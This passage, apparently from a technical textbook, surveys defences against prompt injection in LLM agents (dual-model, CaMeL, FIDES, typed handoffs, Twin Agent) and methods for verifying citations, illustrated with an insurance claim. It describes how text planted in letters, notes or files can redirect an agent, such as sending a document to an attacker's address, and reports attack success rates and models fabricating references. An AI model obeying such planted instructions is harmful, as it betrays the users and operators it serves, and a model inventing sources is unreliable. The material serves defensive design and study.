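Besides context minimization, which removes text after use, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe five patterns that separate reading from acting. In the strictest, the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A customer-service chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the last order or point the customer to the password settings. Text in the order data cannot steer the model because the model never sees it. The request still determines the action, so every action on the list has to be harmless even if the model picks it by mistake.

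In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data. If a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, the assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third call, but it can change the body of the email. A plan made of harmless-looking tools can still be dangerous. If a file assistant plans to search for files and move them, planted text could make it move confidential files to a public network drive.

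The map-reduce pattern processes each document in a separate quarantined model call. In a search for this month's invoices, for example, each call reads one file and returns only yes or no, and a later step emails the files marked yes. Malicious text in a file can cause that file to be marked as an invoice, but it cannot affect the verdict on any other file, and an attacker could get the same result by submitting an actual invoice. The later step can be plain code, or a model if code first checks that the results have a restricted form.

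Willison's dual-model pattern is more general. A privileged model has the tools but sees no untrusted text, a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and ordinary code called the controller passes data between them. If a claims handler asks for a summary of the letter, the steps are:

1. The privileged model requests the letter. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name $VAR1.
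2. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
3. The controller inserts the letter into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model requests that the handler see $VAR2, and the controller displays the text.

The privileged model handles only the two names. But planted text can still determine what $VAR2 contains, and a false summary can mislead the handler. Willison calls the solution "pretty bad" because it makes software complicated and fails if a single mistake exposes the privileged model to untrusted text.

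In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program that calls tools and quarantined models, and other software runs it. The table applies all five patterns to the hotel claim.

| Pattern | What text planted in the letter can still change |
|---|---|
| Action-selector | Which listed action runs, if the letter itself is the request |
| Plan-then-execute | The amount, and any other value the plan leaves open |
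| Map-reduce | The facts taken from the letter, but not those from the invoice or the doctor's note |
| Dual-model | The contents of a variable, such as an account number taken from the letter |
| Code-then-execute | The same values, unless the software running the program checks where they came from |

### Which types may cross from the quarantined side

A privileged model that sees only variable names cannot decide whether to pay, because the decision depends on what the documents contain. Willison made one exception, letting the model see a category from a fixed list that code can verify. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this to a general method. The quarantined model may pass on whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list that the developer has vetted, and may combine them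 in objects and in lists of limited length. Schema enforcement ensures that the output contains nothing else. The model may not pass on free text, because any text field long enough to be useful can also hold an instruction.

The researchers built three agents that have to act on untrusted content:

- **Shopping:** A quarantined model gives every product review a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The buying agent receives the median scores and the number of reviews.
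- **Scheduling:** A quarantined model converts the other person's emails into a list of fixed time slots. The description of the meeting stays in a variable.
- **Bug fixing:** A quarantined agent converts a public bug report into a bug category and a list of files and line numbers. A planner that has not seen the report writes three plans, and a judge that has seen it returns only the number of the best one. The agent that writes the fix starts from a clean copy of the code.

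| Task and model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, typed handoff | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, typed handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling, GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The restriction did not reduce performance where scores or time slots contained all the information the task needed. Bug reports explain the problem in words, and without those words the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Designing the handoff for bug fixing also took considerable testing, which an insurer with many kinds of claim would have to repeat.

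The zeros cover only attacks that make the agent follow a planted instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude misinformation, such as a review that earns an undeserved score or a report that points to the wrong file. Taking the median limits the effect of one false review, but not of many.

### How much an output can carry

A simple bound makes the case against free text more precise. An output with N permitted values carries at most log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The claim's schema has 5 decisions, 5,001 amounts and 20 reason codes, so these three fields together carry at most

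log₂(5 × 5,001 × 20) = log₂ 500,100 ≈ 18.9 bits

A free-text field of 200 characters, each chosen from the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard, carries up to

200 × log₂ 95 ≈ 1,314 bits

The bound helps only if every field has a limit. The claim's evidence list has a minimum length but no maximum, and its passage numbers have no upper limit, so in principle it can carry any amount of information. If the insurer allows at most five items and passage numbers from 0 to 999, the list adds about 61 bits. Bits also add up over repeated calls, so a privileged model that may send a quarantined one a hundred yes-or-no questions can receive 100 bits.

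Planted text cannot pass a paragraph of instructions to the next model in 18.9 bits, but one bit is enough to determine whether the system pays 640 euros or 5,000. The number of bits that can cross is therefore a poor guide to how much harm planted text can do.

The insurer therefore gains more by restricting which values are possible than by counting bits. The quarantined call that reads the letter returns a date and a reason but no amount. If the assessment rules also require the full 640 euros for "pay", a lower amount for a partial payment and zero for the other three decisions, only 643 of the 25,005 combinations of decision and amount remain, and none of them pays 5,000 euros.

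### Labels that follow data

Fixed fields suit a pipeline whose steps are known in advance. For agents and larger pipelines, information-flow control offers a general rule: every value carries labels, and code computes the labels of anything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for integrity and one for confidentiality. In a detailed version, the integrity label lists everyone who could have written the value, and the confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. If code or a model derives z from x and y, then

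writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

More people could have influenced the result, and fewer may read it. In the simplest version, combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data.

Suppose the claims handler and a medical reviewer may read the doctor's note, and the claims handler and the hotel may read the invoice. Only the claims handler, then, may read a summary of both. If a step would email the summary to the hotel, code compares the recipient with the summary's label and blocks the call. For integrity, a strict policy allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced the call and its arguments is trusted. A looser policy can set different conditions for each argument, for example requiring a trusted recipient for a message but accepting untrusted text in its body.

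CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds such labels to the code-then-execute pattern. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's developers had found a flaw in the dual-model pattern. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document and mention that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so text planted in the notes can substitute an attacker's address. The privileged model then follows its original plan and sends the document to the attacker without ever seeing the address.

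In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which variables each value came from. If the program takes an address from a set of notes, for example, the address counts as untrusted. The interpreter then checks the policy before sending anything there, and can refuse or ask the user. The quarantined model, which reads the untrusted documents, can be small enough to run on the user's own machine, so the provider of the privileged model need not see them. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who receive many questions may start approving everything.

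FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes. Whenever a tool returns data, code compares the data's label with the label on the agent's context, which is everything the agent has read so far. If the data are less trusted, the code stores them in a variable and shows the agent only the variable's name. The agent can have a quarantined model extract an answer from the variable. The answer's label can include its type, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no but reject untrusted text.

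These labels follow values, but an observer can also learn from actions. If the insurer emails the hotel only when the doctor's note does not cover the travel dates, anyone who sees the email arrive can tell that the dates are not covered, even if the email quotes nothing from the note. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because doing so would block most useful actions.

### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

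Researchers usually test these systems on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications built for testing prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four environments: office software, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases. Ordinary code checks the final state of the applications to determine whether the user's task and the attacker's goal succeeded, because planted text could also fool a model acting as judge.

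Costa and colleagues ran the tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
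| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The perfect security score depends partly on how the researchers set up the test. They labelled the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, but an insurer has no list of the fields an attacker will use. They also did not count it as a failure when planted text changed the wording of an output without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality.

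The ordinary agent loses tasks because labels spread through its context. The context is a single text, and code cannot determine which part of it influenced a given output, so the whole context takes the combined label of everything in it. One untrusted message then makes every later tool call untrusted. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it requires, but the policy blocks the transfer once the agent has read the file. FIDES also fails these tasks, as it should, because the policy cannot distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. The ordinary agent's losses were smaller on travel tasks because many travel tools may use untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks.

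A more capable model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent, and its average lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

Keeping untrusted text out of the context does not ensure a sound decision. In one banking task, the user wanted the password changed if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES had put the transaction's description in a variable, so the agent judged by the amount alone and changed the password. The change complied with the policy because no untrusted text had influenced the decision.

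### Attempts in 2026 to recover the lost tasks

One approach lets an agent that reads untrusted data keep some of its tools. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a system of this kind called ELBA. Its agents write programs in Haskell, where a program's type specifies what outside effects it may have. A checker rejects programs with forbidden effects before they run, and an existing library tracks labels while the accepted programs run. An agent can delegate a subtask to a second agent, whose privileges drop to the level of whatever it reads. The second agent returns a labelled value that the first can pass on without reading, so the first agent's context stays trusted. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

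The four models in that comparison resisted all 105 Slack attacks even without policies, so the standard attacks are no longer a good test of a defence. The ELBA evaluation therefore simulated a worst case in which a planted instruction always takes over the agent that reads it. Each row covers 735 runs.

| Model | Attacks succeeded, no policies | Attacks succeeded, policies | Tasks completed, no policies | Tasks completed, policies |
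|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The policies worked even though the reading agent no longer resisted instructions in untrusted text. They also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed by 33 to 44 percent, so newer models have not removed the trade-off between security and task completion.

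Losses could differ on other kinds of task. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, a newer test with longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful. A defence that ignores all third-party instructions would do badly on this test.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets free text pass between two agents, but only as short hints. One agent reads everything but cannot perform privileged actions. At each step, it looks at what the acting agent has done and can send it a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters about what to do next. A detector screens the hint for planted instructions. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this design completed 62.9 percent of tasks, compared with 61.9 percent for an undefended agent and 30.9 percent for CaMeL. Only 0.1 percent of attacks on Twin Agent succeeded. The comparison is slightly unfair to CaMeL, because the researchers cut its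 retries from ten to three to save computation, and its developers had reported about 35 percent. On bug fixing with GPT-5.2, where typed handoffs had lost a third of the fixes, Twin Agent did as well as the undefended agent.

A 200-character hint can carry 1,314 bits, so the capacity bound offers little protection here. Twin Agent relies instead on the observation that the strongest models rarely follow short planted instructions. Hu and colleagues attacked their own system with knowledge of its design and succeeded in 11 of 232 bug-fixing tasks (4.7 percent), using hints of up to 100 characters. Repeating those 11 tasks five times each produced no further successes, which suggests that chance played a part. Even occasional successes are a risk for a payment system, because an attacker can submit many claims. Twin Agent has no formal guarantee, and it cost about twice as much to run as the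 undefended agent on these tasks.

A narrower policy can also let agents complete more tasks. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses labels only to protect confidential records. Its program, FlowSeal, intercepts every call that writes or shares data, whether or not the agent has recognised a privacy risk. Code checks the labels and the destination. Where necessary, a separate model call that does not see the conversation compares the outgoing text with the protected records. Across the tests, 0 to 3.3 percent of protected items leaked, and the agents completed 72.4 percent of harmless tasks, against 75.9 percent for the best competing defence. The insurer could use FlowSeal to keep a diagnosis out of an email to the hotel, but would need other controls for the payment because FlowSeal does not address prompt injection.

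### Labels on the hotel payment

Under the strict integrity policy, the insurer could never pay a claim that includes a letter. The letter's untrusted label passes to the date and reason extracted from it, and then to the decision, so the policy blocks even the honest claim for 640 euros.

The insurer needs an exception, and it can keep the exception small by labelling each part of the payment separately.

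| Part of the payment | Where it comes from | Can the letter change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The account in the claim record | No |
| Amount | The claim record, minus deductions that code calculates from the policy record | No |
| Decision to pay | The assessment, which uses the date and reason from the letter | Yes |

The policy then accepts an untrusted decision only if the payee and the amount are trusted, the claim passes its four rules, and the approval gate has recorded a valid decision. Planted text could still produce a false date or reason, turning a refusal into a payment of 640 euros to the traveller's own account. The traveller could get the same result by lying in the letter.

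The label on the amount guarantees only that the letter did not change it, which is why the policy still needs the arithmetic rule.

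## Evidence pointers and the checks that code can make

The arithmetic rule compares the proposed 640 euros with figures that a model read from the invoice. To check those figures, the insurer needs to know which line of the invoice the model used. The claim's schema already has fields for a document name and a passage number. These lead a reader to a passage, but they do not show whether the text has changed since the model read it or whether the model gave the wrong passage number.

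### The five parts of a pointer

A complete evidence pointer consists of a document identifier, a version, a start position, an end position and the quoted words. The version can be a hash, a short code that changes whenever the document's content changes. For the hotel claim, the model and the code around it might produce this list:

```json
"evidence": [
  {"supports": "amount_eur",
   "document": "invoice", "version": "9f2c41d7",
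   "start": 212, "end": 229,
   "quote": "Total: EUR 640.00"},
  {"supports": "decision",
   "document": "policy", "version": "b70e55a3",
   "start": 4810, "end": 4882,
   "quote": "We pay for unused accommodation if illness prevents you from travelling."}
]
```

The additional field "supports" links each pointer to a statement in the response. Positions are counted in characters from zero, and the end position is that of the first character after the passage, so the invoice quotation has 229 − 212 = 17 characters. Every program that handles the pointer must count the same way. A euro sign is one character but takes three bytes in UTF-8, the most common text encoding, so a program that counts bytes would be off by two places for every euro sign before the passage.

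The positions refer to the text that code extracted from the PDF. The insurer has to keep that exact text, because another extraction program might add line breaks and shift every position after them.

### The checks in order

Code can check the following without understanding the documents:

1. The identifier belongs to the set of documents supplied for this request. A pointer to another customer's invoice fails even if the insurer has that invoice in its archive.
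2. The version matches the supplied one. A pointer from an earlier assessment fails if the insurer has since replaced the policy wording, because the same positions may now contain different words.
3. The positions exist in the stored text.
4. The quotation equals the stored text between those positions.
5. Every material statement has at least one pointer that passed the other checks. A statement is material if an error in it could change the payment, which here applies to the amount, the reason and the decision.

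The list above fails the last check because it has no pointer for the reason "illness". The policy clause covers illness in general, but the file must also show that this traveller was ill. The model should add a pointer to the extract from the letter or to the result of the check on the doctor's note. The schema alone would accept the list because it requires only one evidence item.

In Python, the checks look like this:

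```python
def check_evidence(response, supplied):
    errors, covered = [], set()
    for p in response.evidence:
        doc = supplied.get(p.document)
        if doc is None:
            errors.append((p, "document not supplied"))
        elif p.version != doc.version:
            errors.append((p, "wrong version"))
        elif not 0 <= p.start < p.end <= len(doc.text):
            errors.append((p, "no such position"))
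        elif doc.text[p.start:p.end] != p.quote:
            errors.append((p, "quotation differs"))
        else:
            covered.add(p.supports)
    for s in ("amount_eur", "reason_code", "decision"):
        if s not in covered:
            errors.append((s, "no evidence"))
    return errors
```

If the function returns no errors, the next check is whether the passages support the statements. If it returns any, the payment stays blocked. If the error is a wrong version, code restarts the assessment with the current documents. For any other error, code calls the model once more with the list of errors, and if the second response also fails, the claim goes to a person.

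A person should also see the claim if the second response passes but proposes a different decision or amount, because the model may have changed its answer to fit a passage it could quote. Code should not delete a faulty pointer and continue, even if another pointer covers the same statement, because a quotation that appears nowhere in the invoice suggests that the model misread the invoice.

### A closed set in a working system

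*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) describes a system with a similar procedure. The system answers questions about photonics, the technology of light, from a collection of papers and patents. Each citation in an answer must be a pair of document and passage identifiers from the current session's evidence table.

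1. Code gives every source a standard identifier, such as the DOI that publishers assign to a paper.
2. It matches the citations in the draft answer to these identifiers.
3. It rejects any citation whose identifier is not in the session's evidence.
4. It produces a table that links each individual claim to at least one passage, with positions.
5. It releases the answer and its references, or gives no answer.

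If a check fails, the system either returns once to its starting step or gives no answer.

A closed set prevents the model from citing sources that the system never retrieved, but the model can still cite the wrong retrieved source. On 60 test questions, cited sources matched the expected ones with an F1 score of only 0.523. Bhavsar and colleagues report fewer fabricated references than with a plain GPT call, but give no rate. The share of answers that contradicted the reference answer fell from 20 to 3 percent. The citation rule probably accounts for only part of that drop, because the system also searched for documents and withheld answers when its confidence was low.

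### Genuine quotations that fail an exact match

Strict matching rejects many quotations that are in the source. In *TenetBench* (2026), a test of models against Russian professional codes of ethics, a judging model had to quote the part of an answer that broke a rule. Of its 1,343 quotations, 837 matched exactly. Another 288 differed only because the judge had left out formatting symbols, 133 were shortened or reordered, and 85 were absent from the answer.

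Some quotation checks fail because of the surrounding software. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12 percent of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched the source text. Quotations containing quotation marks could fail because the database query added a backslash before each mark in the source text.

*GRACE* (2026), a set of questions about Canadian law, handles this by sorting quotations into levels. A quotation can match exactly, after code standardizes spacing and formatting, or after code also removes items such as section notes and final punctuation. The next level accepts separate fragments if each appears word for word in the act. The model that wrote the questions often joined the opening of a provision to the relevant subparagraph, which is a legitimate way to quote a statute. The researchers removed questions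 whose quotations met none of these levels.

The insurer can safely ignore differences in spacing, but looser matching rules could accept a quotation that means something different from the source. If code removed all punctuation, 640.00 would match 64,000. If it accepted joined fragments, a quotation could leave out an exception between them. The insurer should require a separate pointer for each fragment so that the gap is visible.

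Many recent models quote accurately enough for a strict rule to be practical. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines. The models had to follow each claim with a section name and a short quotation from that section. The last column of the table also counts quotations that differed only in capitals, minor symbols or formatting, or that had an ellipsis in the middle.

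| Model | Claims with a citation | Quotations matching exactly | Matching with allowances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 94.3% | 97.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 44.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 55.8% | 66.2% |

The two smaller models also tended to misplace citations. GPT-4.1 mini often collected them at the end of the answer, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes added a summary without citations. An insurer that uses a small model to save money should therefore expect more claims to go to its staff.

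The share of matching quotations can be misleading on its own. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) defines it as

grounding rate = N(exact) / N(evidence) × 100

where N(evidence) is the number of quotations the model produced and N(exact) the number found word for word in the source. A response with three material statements and one correct quotation scores 100 percent. The insurer therefore needs to record coverage as well. Neither figure measures whether a passage supports its statement, and in the clinical study many accurate quotations supported only part of theirs.

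### Three ways to produce pointers

The model can write pointers while it answers, code can search for them afterwards, or the provider's interface can attach them.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two approaches, using Llama 3.1 8B for all but one of eight methods. Adding citations afterwards usually found more of the expected sources. On one set of open questions, the more advanced methods found 75 percent of them when citing afterwards and 37 percent when citing during writing. On a fact-checking test, citing during writing had a higher correctness score, 94 percent against 75, but found only 27 percent of the expected sources against 74. Human reviewers saw invented or unlisted sources with both approaches, at average rates of 37 percent for citing afterwards and 41 percent for citing during writing, so neither approach can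 replace the closed-set check.

Searching afterwards has another weakness for the insurer, because it looks for a passage that resembles the answer, which may not be the one the model relied on. If the model wrongly proposed 460 euros, the search could return any invoice line containing 460, such as one with a booking number.

Anthropic's *Citations* documents an example of the third approach. The service splits a plain-text document into sentences and returns the document's place in the request, the start and end positions and the quoted text. Anthropic guarantees that these pointers are valid for the supplied documents. The insurer's code still has to add its own identifier and version, and the feature has other limits:

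- For a PDF, it returns page numbers instead of character positions.
- It cannot cite a scan without extractable text, which could rule out the doctor's note.
- It does not guarantee a citation for every field.
- It does not work with an enforced output schema. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a request turns on both, and AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* describes the same restriction for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service.

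Anthropic suggests asking the model for one line per field and having code convert the lines into structured data. If a prompt asks only for JSON, the model may return few or no citations.

The insurer can instead keep its schema and split the work between the model and code. The model returns a document name, a passage number and a quotation. Code then finds the quotation in that passage and fills in the positions and the version. If the model names passage 5 but quotes passage 4, the search fails, revealing a mistake that a passage number alone would not reveal. If the quoted words occur twice in the passage, code prompts the model for a longer quotation.

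The schema could also list the valid passages for each claim, so that constrained decoding would prevent the model from citing any others. But checking the citations afterwards is faster, because this approach would require a new schema for each claim, and AWS says compiling one can take up to about 90 seconds.

The quotation is the schema's first free-text field. The model could copy an instruction planted in the invoice into this field word for word, and the quotation would pass every check. Code should therefore show the quotation only to people and to quarantined calls.

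### The right document but the wrong passage

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) tested pointers made of a document identifier and a quotation, using two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B, and three sets of questions. The table gives F1 scores from 0 to 100 for finding the right document and the right passage. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B, and the last row uses answers from Gemma 3 12B.

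| Method | General knowledge: document | General knowledge: passage | Biomedicine: document | Biomedicine: passage | 32 fields: document | 32 fields: passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the pointer | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Model writes it under constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Model writes it, code corrects the quotation | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
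| Code searches after the answer | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

Every method found the right document more reliably than the right passage. The general-knowledge scores are probably higher because those questions came with 1.6 documents on average, compared with five for biomedicine. The passage scores may be somewhat too low, because each quotation was checked against a reference passage and another passage could support the answer equally well. Both models are small, so a large current model would probably do better.

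Constrained decoding allowed only words from the named document inside a quotation. Any finished quotation was therefore genuine, but the model could fail to finish one. On the general-knowledge questions, all three retries failed about 40 percent of the time, and the system then gave no answer.

When code corrected a quotation, it looked for the most similar passage in the named document. It divided the number of words the two passages shared by the total number of distinct words across both, and accepted a score of at least 0.7. This is risky for an insurance policy, because code could replace a quotation about what is covered with one from an exclusion. "We pay for unused accommodation" and "We do not pay for unused accommodation" share five of seven words, a score of 0.71. The insurer should use such a match only to suggest a passage to a member of staff.

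The order of the documents also affected which ones were cited. In biomedicine, 81.8 percent of citations went to the first two of the five documents. The assessing call also receives five documents, so the insurer should shuffle them in tests to see whether the pointers change.

### References to sources that do not exist

The insurer can check every pointer against a fixed set of documents because it holds them all. When a model cites from memory, there is no such set to check against, and the model can give a complete reference to a source that doesn't exist.

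Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models for short academic texts with references on 144 topics. The models received no sources and had to give a title, authors, journal or conference, and year for each reference. A program then looked up all 17,443 references in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and scored the best match:

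s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t measures the similarity of the titles, a the overlap of the authors' surnames, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the journal or conference names. A reference counted as existing if it scored 0.85 or more, as fabricated if it scored below 0.60, and as unresolved otherwise. A reference with the right title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors scores 0.80, so it is unresolved.

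| Model | Existing references, basic request | Recent years only | Survey of a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

No model exceeded a rate of 0.475 under any of the five sets of instructions. A format check would have helped little with the request for recent work. At most 2.6 percent of those references had a year outside the required range, but almost none of them could be confirmed for three of the four models. The true rates are somewhat uncertain, because the program's labels agreed with human labels in only 75 of 100 sampled cases. In that sample, 16 of the 35 unresolved references were fabricated and 4 were real. The models are older, and newer ones may do better from memory.

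Web search reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents from 2024 and 2025. Between 5 and 18 percent of the addresses did not open, depending on the model. The paper classed an address as fabricated if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3 and 13 percent of all addresses met this definition, although it also covers real pages that no longer open and were never archived.

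More recent figures are lower. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and ran further tests on newer models. Only 1 to 2 percent of the cited addresses were fabricated, but even with real addresses, at least 15 to 20 percent of the claims had no support in any page the search returned.

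Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for testing their own links. The share of links that did not open fell from between 4.9 and 16.0 percent to under 1 percent, although the tool still labelled 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably fabricated. It could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, often because a site blocked automated visits or required payment. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept returning links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds, which is a good reason to limit retries.

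The insurer may need to check the web for some claims, for example to confirm an official travel warning. In those cases, code should fetch the page from a fixed government address, store its text and give it an identifier and a version before the assessing call reads it. The warning becomes part of the closed set, and the model never has to supply an address.

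## Whether the cited evidence supports the statement

A pointer can pass every mechanical check and still mislead. The model supports its decision to pay the hotel claim with this sentence from the policy: "We pay for unused accommodation if illness prevents you from travelling." The document, version, positions and words are all correct. But suppose the next sentence of the policy is "We do not pay if you already had the illness when you booked." If the traveller fell ill two weeks before booking, the insurer owes nothing, but the quotation leaves out the sentence that shows this.

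### Five properties of a citation

| Property | Question | The quoted illness clause |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Does the document contain the quoted words? | Yes |
| Relevance | Does the passage concern the same subject as the statement? | Yes |
| Support | If the passage is true, must the statement be true? | Yes for "the policy covers illness", no for "the insurer owes this traveller 640 euros" |
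| Completeness | Do the cited passages include everything that could change the conclusion? | No, the exclusion is missing |
| Faithfulness | Did the model use the passage to reach its answer? | Impossible to tell from the response |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. A citation can meet the first two conditions but not the third. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can answer from memory and then cite a document that agrees.

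### How to test for support

1. Code or a model splits the answer into single statements. The claim's response consists of fields, so code turns each one into a full sentence, such as "The traveller cancelled because of illness". The bare value "illness" is neither true nor false.
2. Code pairs each statement with the passages it cites.
3. A judge decides whether the passages support the statement.

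The judge can be a person, a language model or a trained classifier. The usual classifier takes a passage and a statement and returns 1 if the statement follows from the passage and 0 otherwise.

A classifier can also make finer distinctions. In *NLPCC 2026 Task 10*, Li, Li and Wan (2026) trained classifiers to sort claims about scientific papers into four groups: the paper supports the claim, the claim overstates the paper, the paper covers the topic but lacks the evidence, or the paper is irrelevant. The average F1 score across the groups was 89.5 percent. The system scored lower, at 76.4 percent, when it also had to find a paragraph that justified the label, though a formatting error in the submission may have lowered that figure.

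Splitting statements as finely as possible can make checking less accurate. In *AtomCite*, a system for checking page citations, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that breaking claims into smaller facts lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points, because one misjudged fact was enough to fail a correct claim.

### Citation recall and citation precision

The standard measures come from the ALCE benchmark, which Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. Let C be the set of passages that a statement s cites, and let φ(C, s) be 1 if those passages together support s and 0 otherwise.

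recall(s) = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, and 0 otherwise

A citation c is irrelevant to a statement s if c alone does not support s (φ(c, s) = 0) and the other citations in C do (φ(C without c, s) = 1).

precision(c) = 1 if recall(s) = 1 and c is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise

Citation recall is the average over all statements, and citation precision is the average over all citations. Here is an example with three statements about the hotel claim:

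| Statement | Cited passages | Recall | Precision of each citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel charged 640 euros | Invoice total | 1 | 1 |
| The traveller cancelled because of illness, which the policy covers | Letter extract; illness clause; check-in time on the invoice | 1 | 1; 1; 0 |
| No exclusion applies | Illness clause | 0 | 0 |

Recall is 2/3 (67 percent) and precision is 3/5 (60 percent). If the model had given no citation for the third statement, precision would have risen to 3/4 but the answer would have been no better, so the insurer needs both figures. Neither figure measures completeness, since recall would have been 100 percent if the model had never mentioned exclusions.

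ALCE has 3,000 questions of three kinds and uses a classifier called TRUE to check whether the citations support the statements. On ambiguous factual questions, the 2023 ChatGPT model had a citation recall of 73.6 percent and a precision of 72.5 percent. On "why" and "how" questions, it had 51.1 percent recall and 50.0 percent precision, and GPT-4 did about as well. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 61.4 percent recall and 58.1 percent precision on ALCE for Llama-3.1-70B, a more recent open model.

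TRUE's verdicts matched those of human judges 85.1 percent of the time for recall and 77.6 percent for precision. TRUE has no category for partial support. Its scores also become too high when a system uses them to choose its answers. When Gao and colleagues generated four answers and kept the one with the highest automatic recall, automatic recall averaged 83.9 percent, while human judges put recall at 79.3 percent. Without this selection, the two scores were almost equal.

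### Checking support while writing the answer

*VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) checks support while the answer is being written. The model drafts an answer with citations, and TRUE removes every statement that the cited passages do not support. The model then reads each passage separately and extracts more statements, which go through the same check. Finally, the model merges the remaining statements into one answer.

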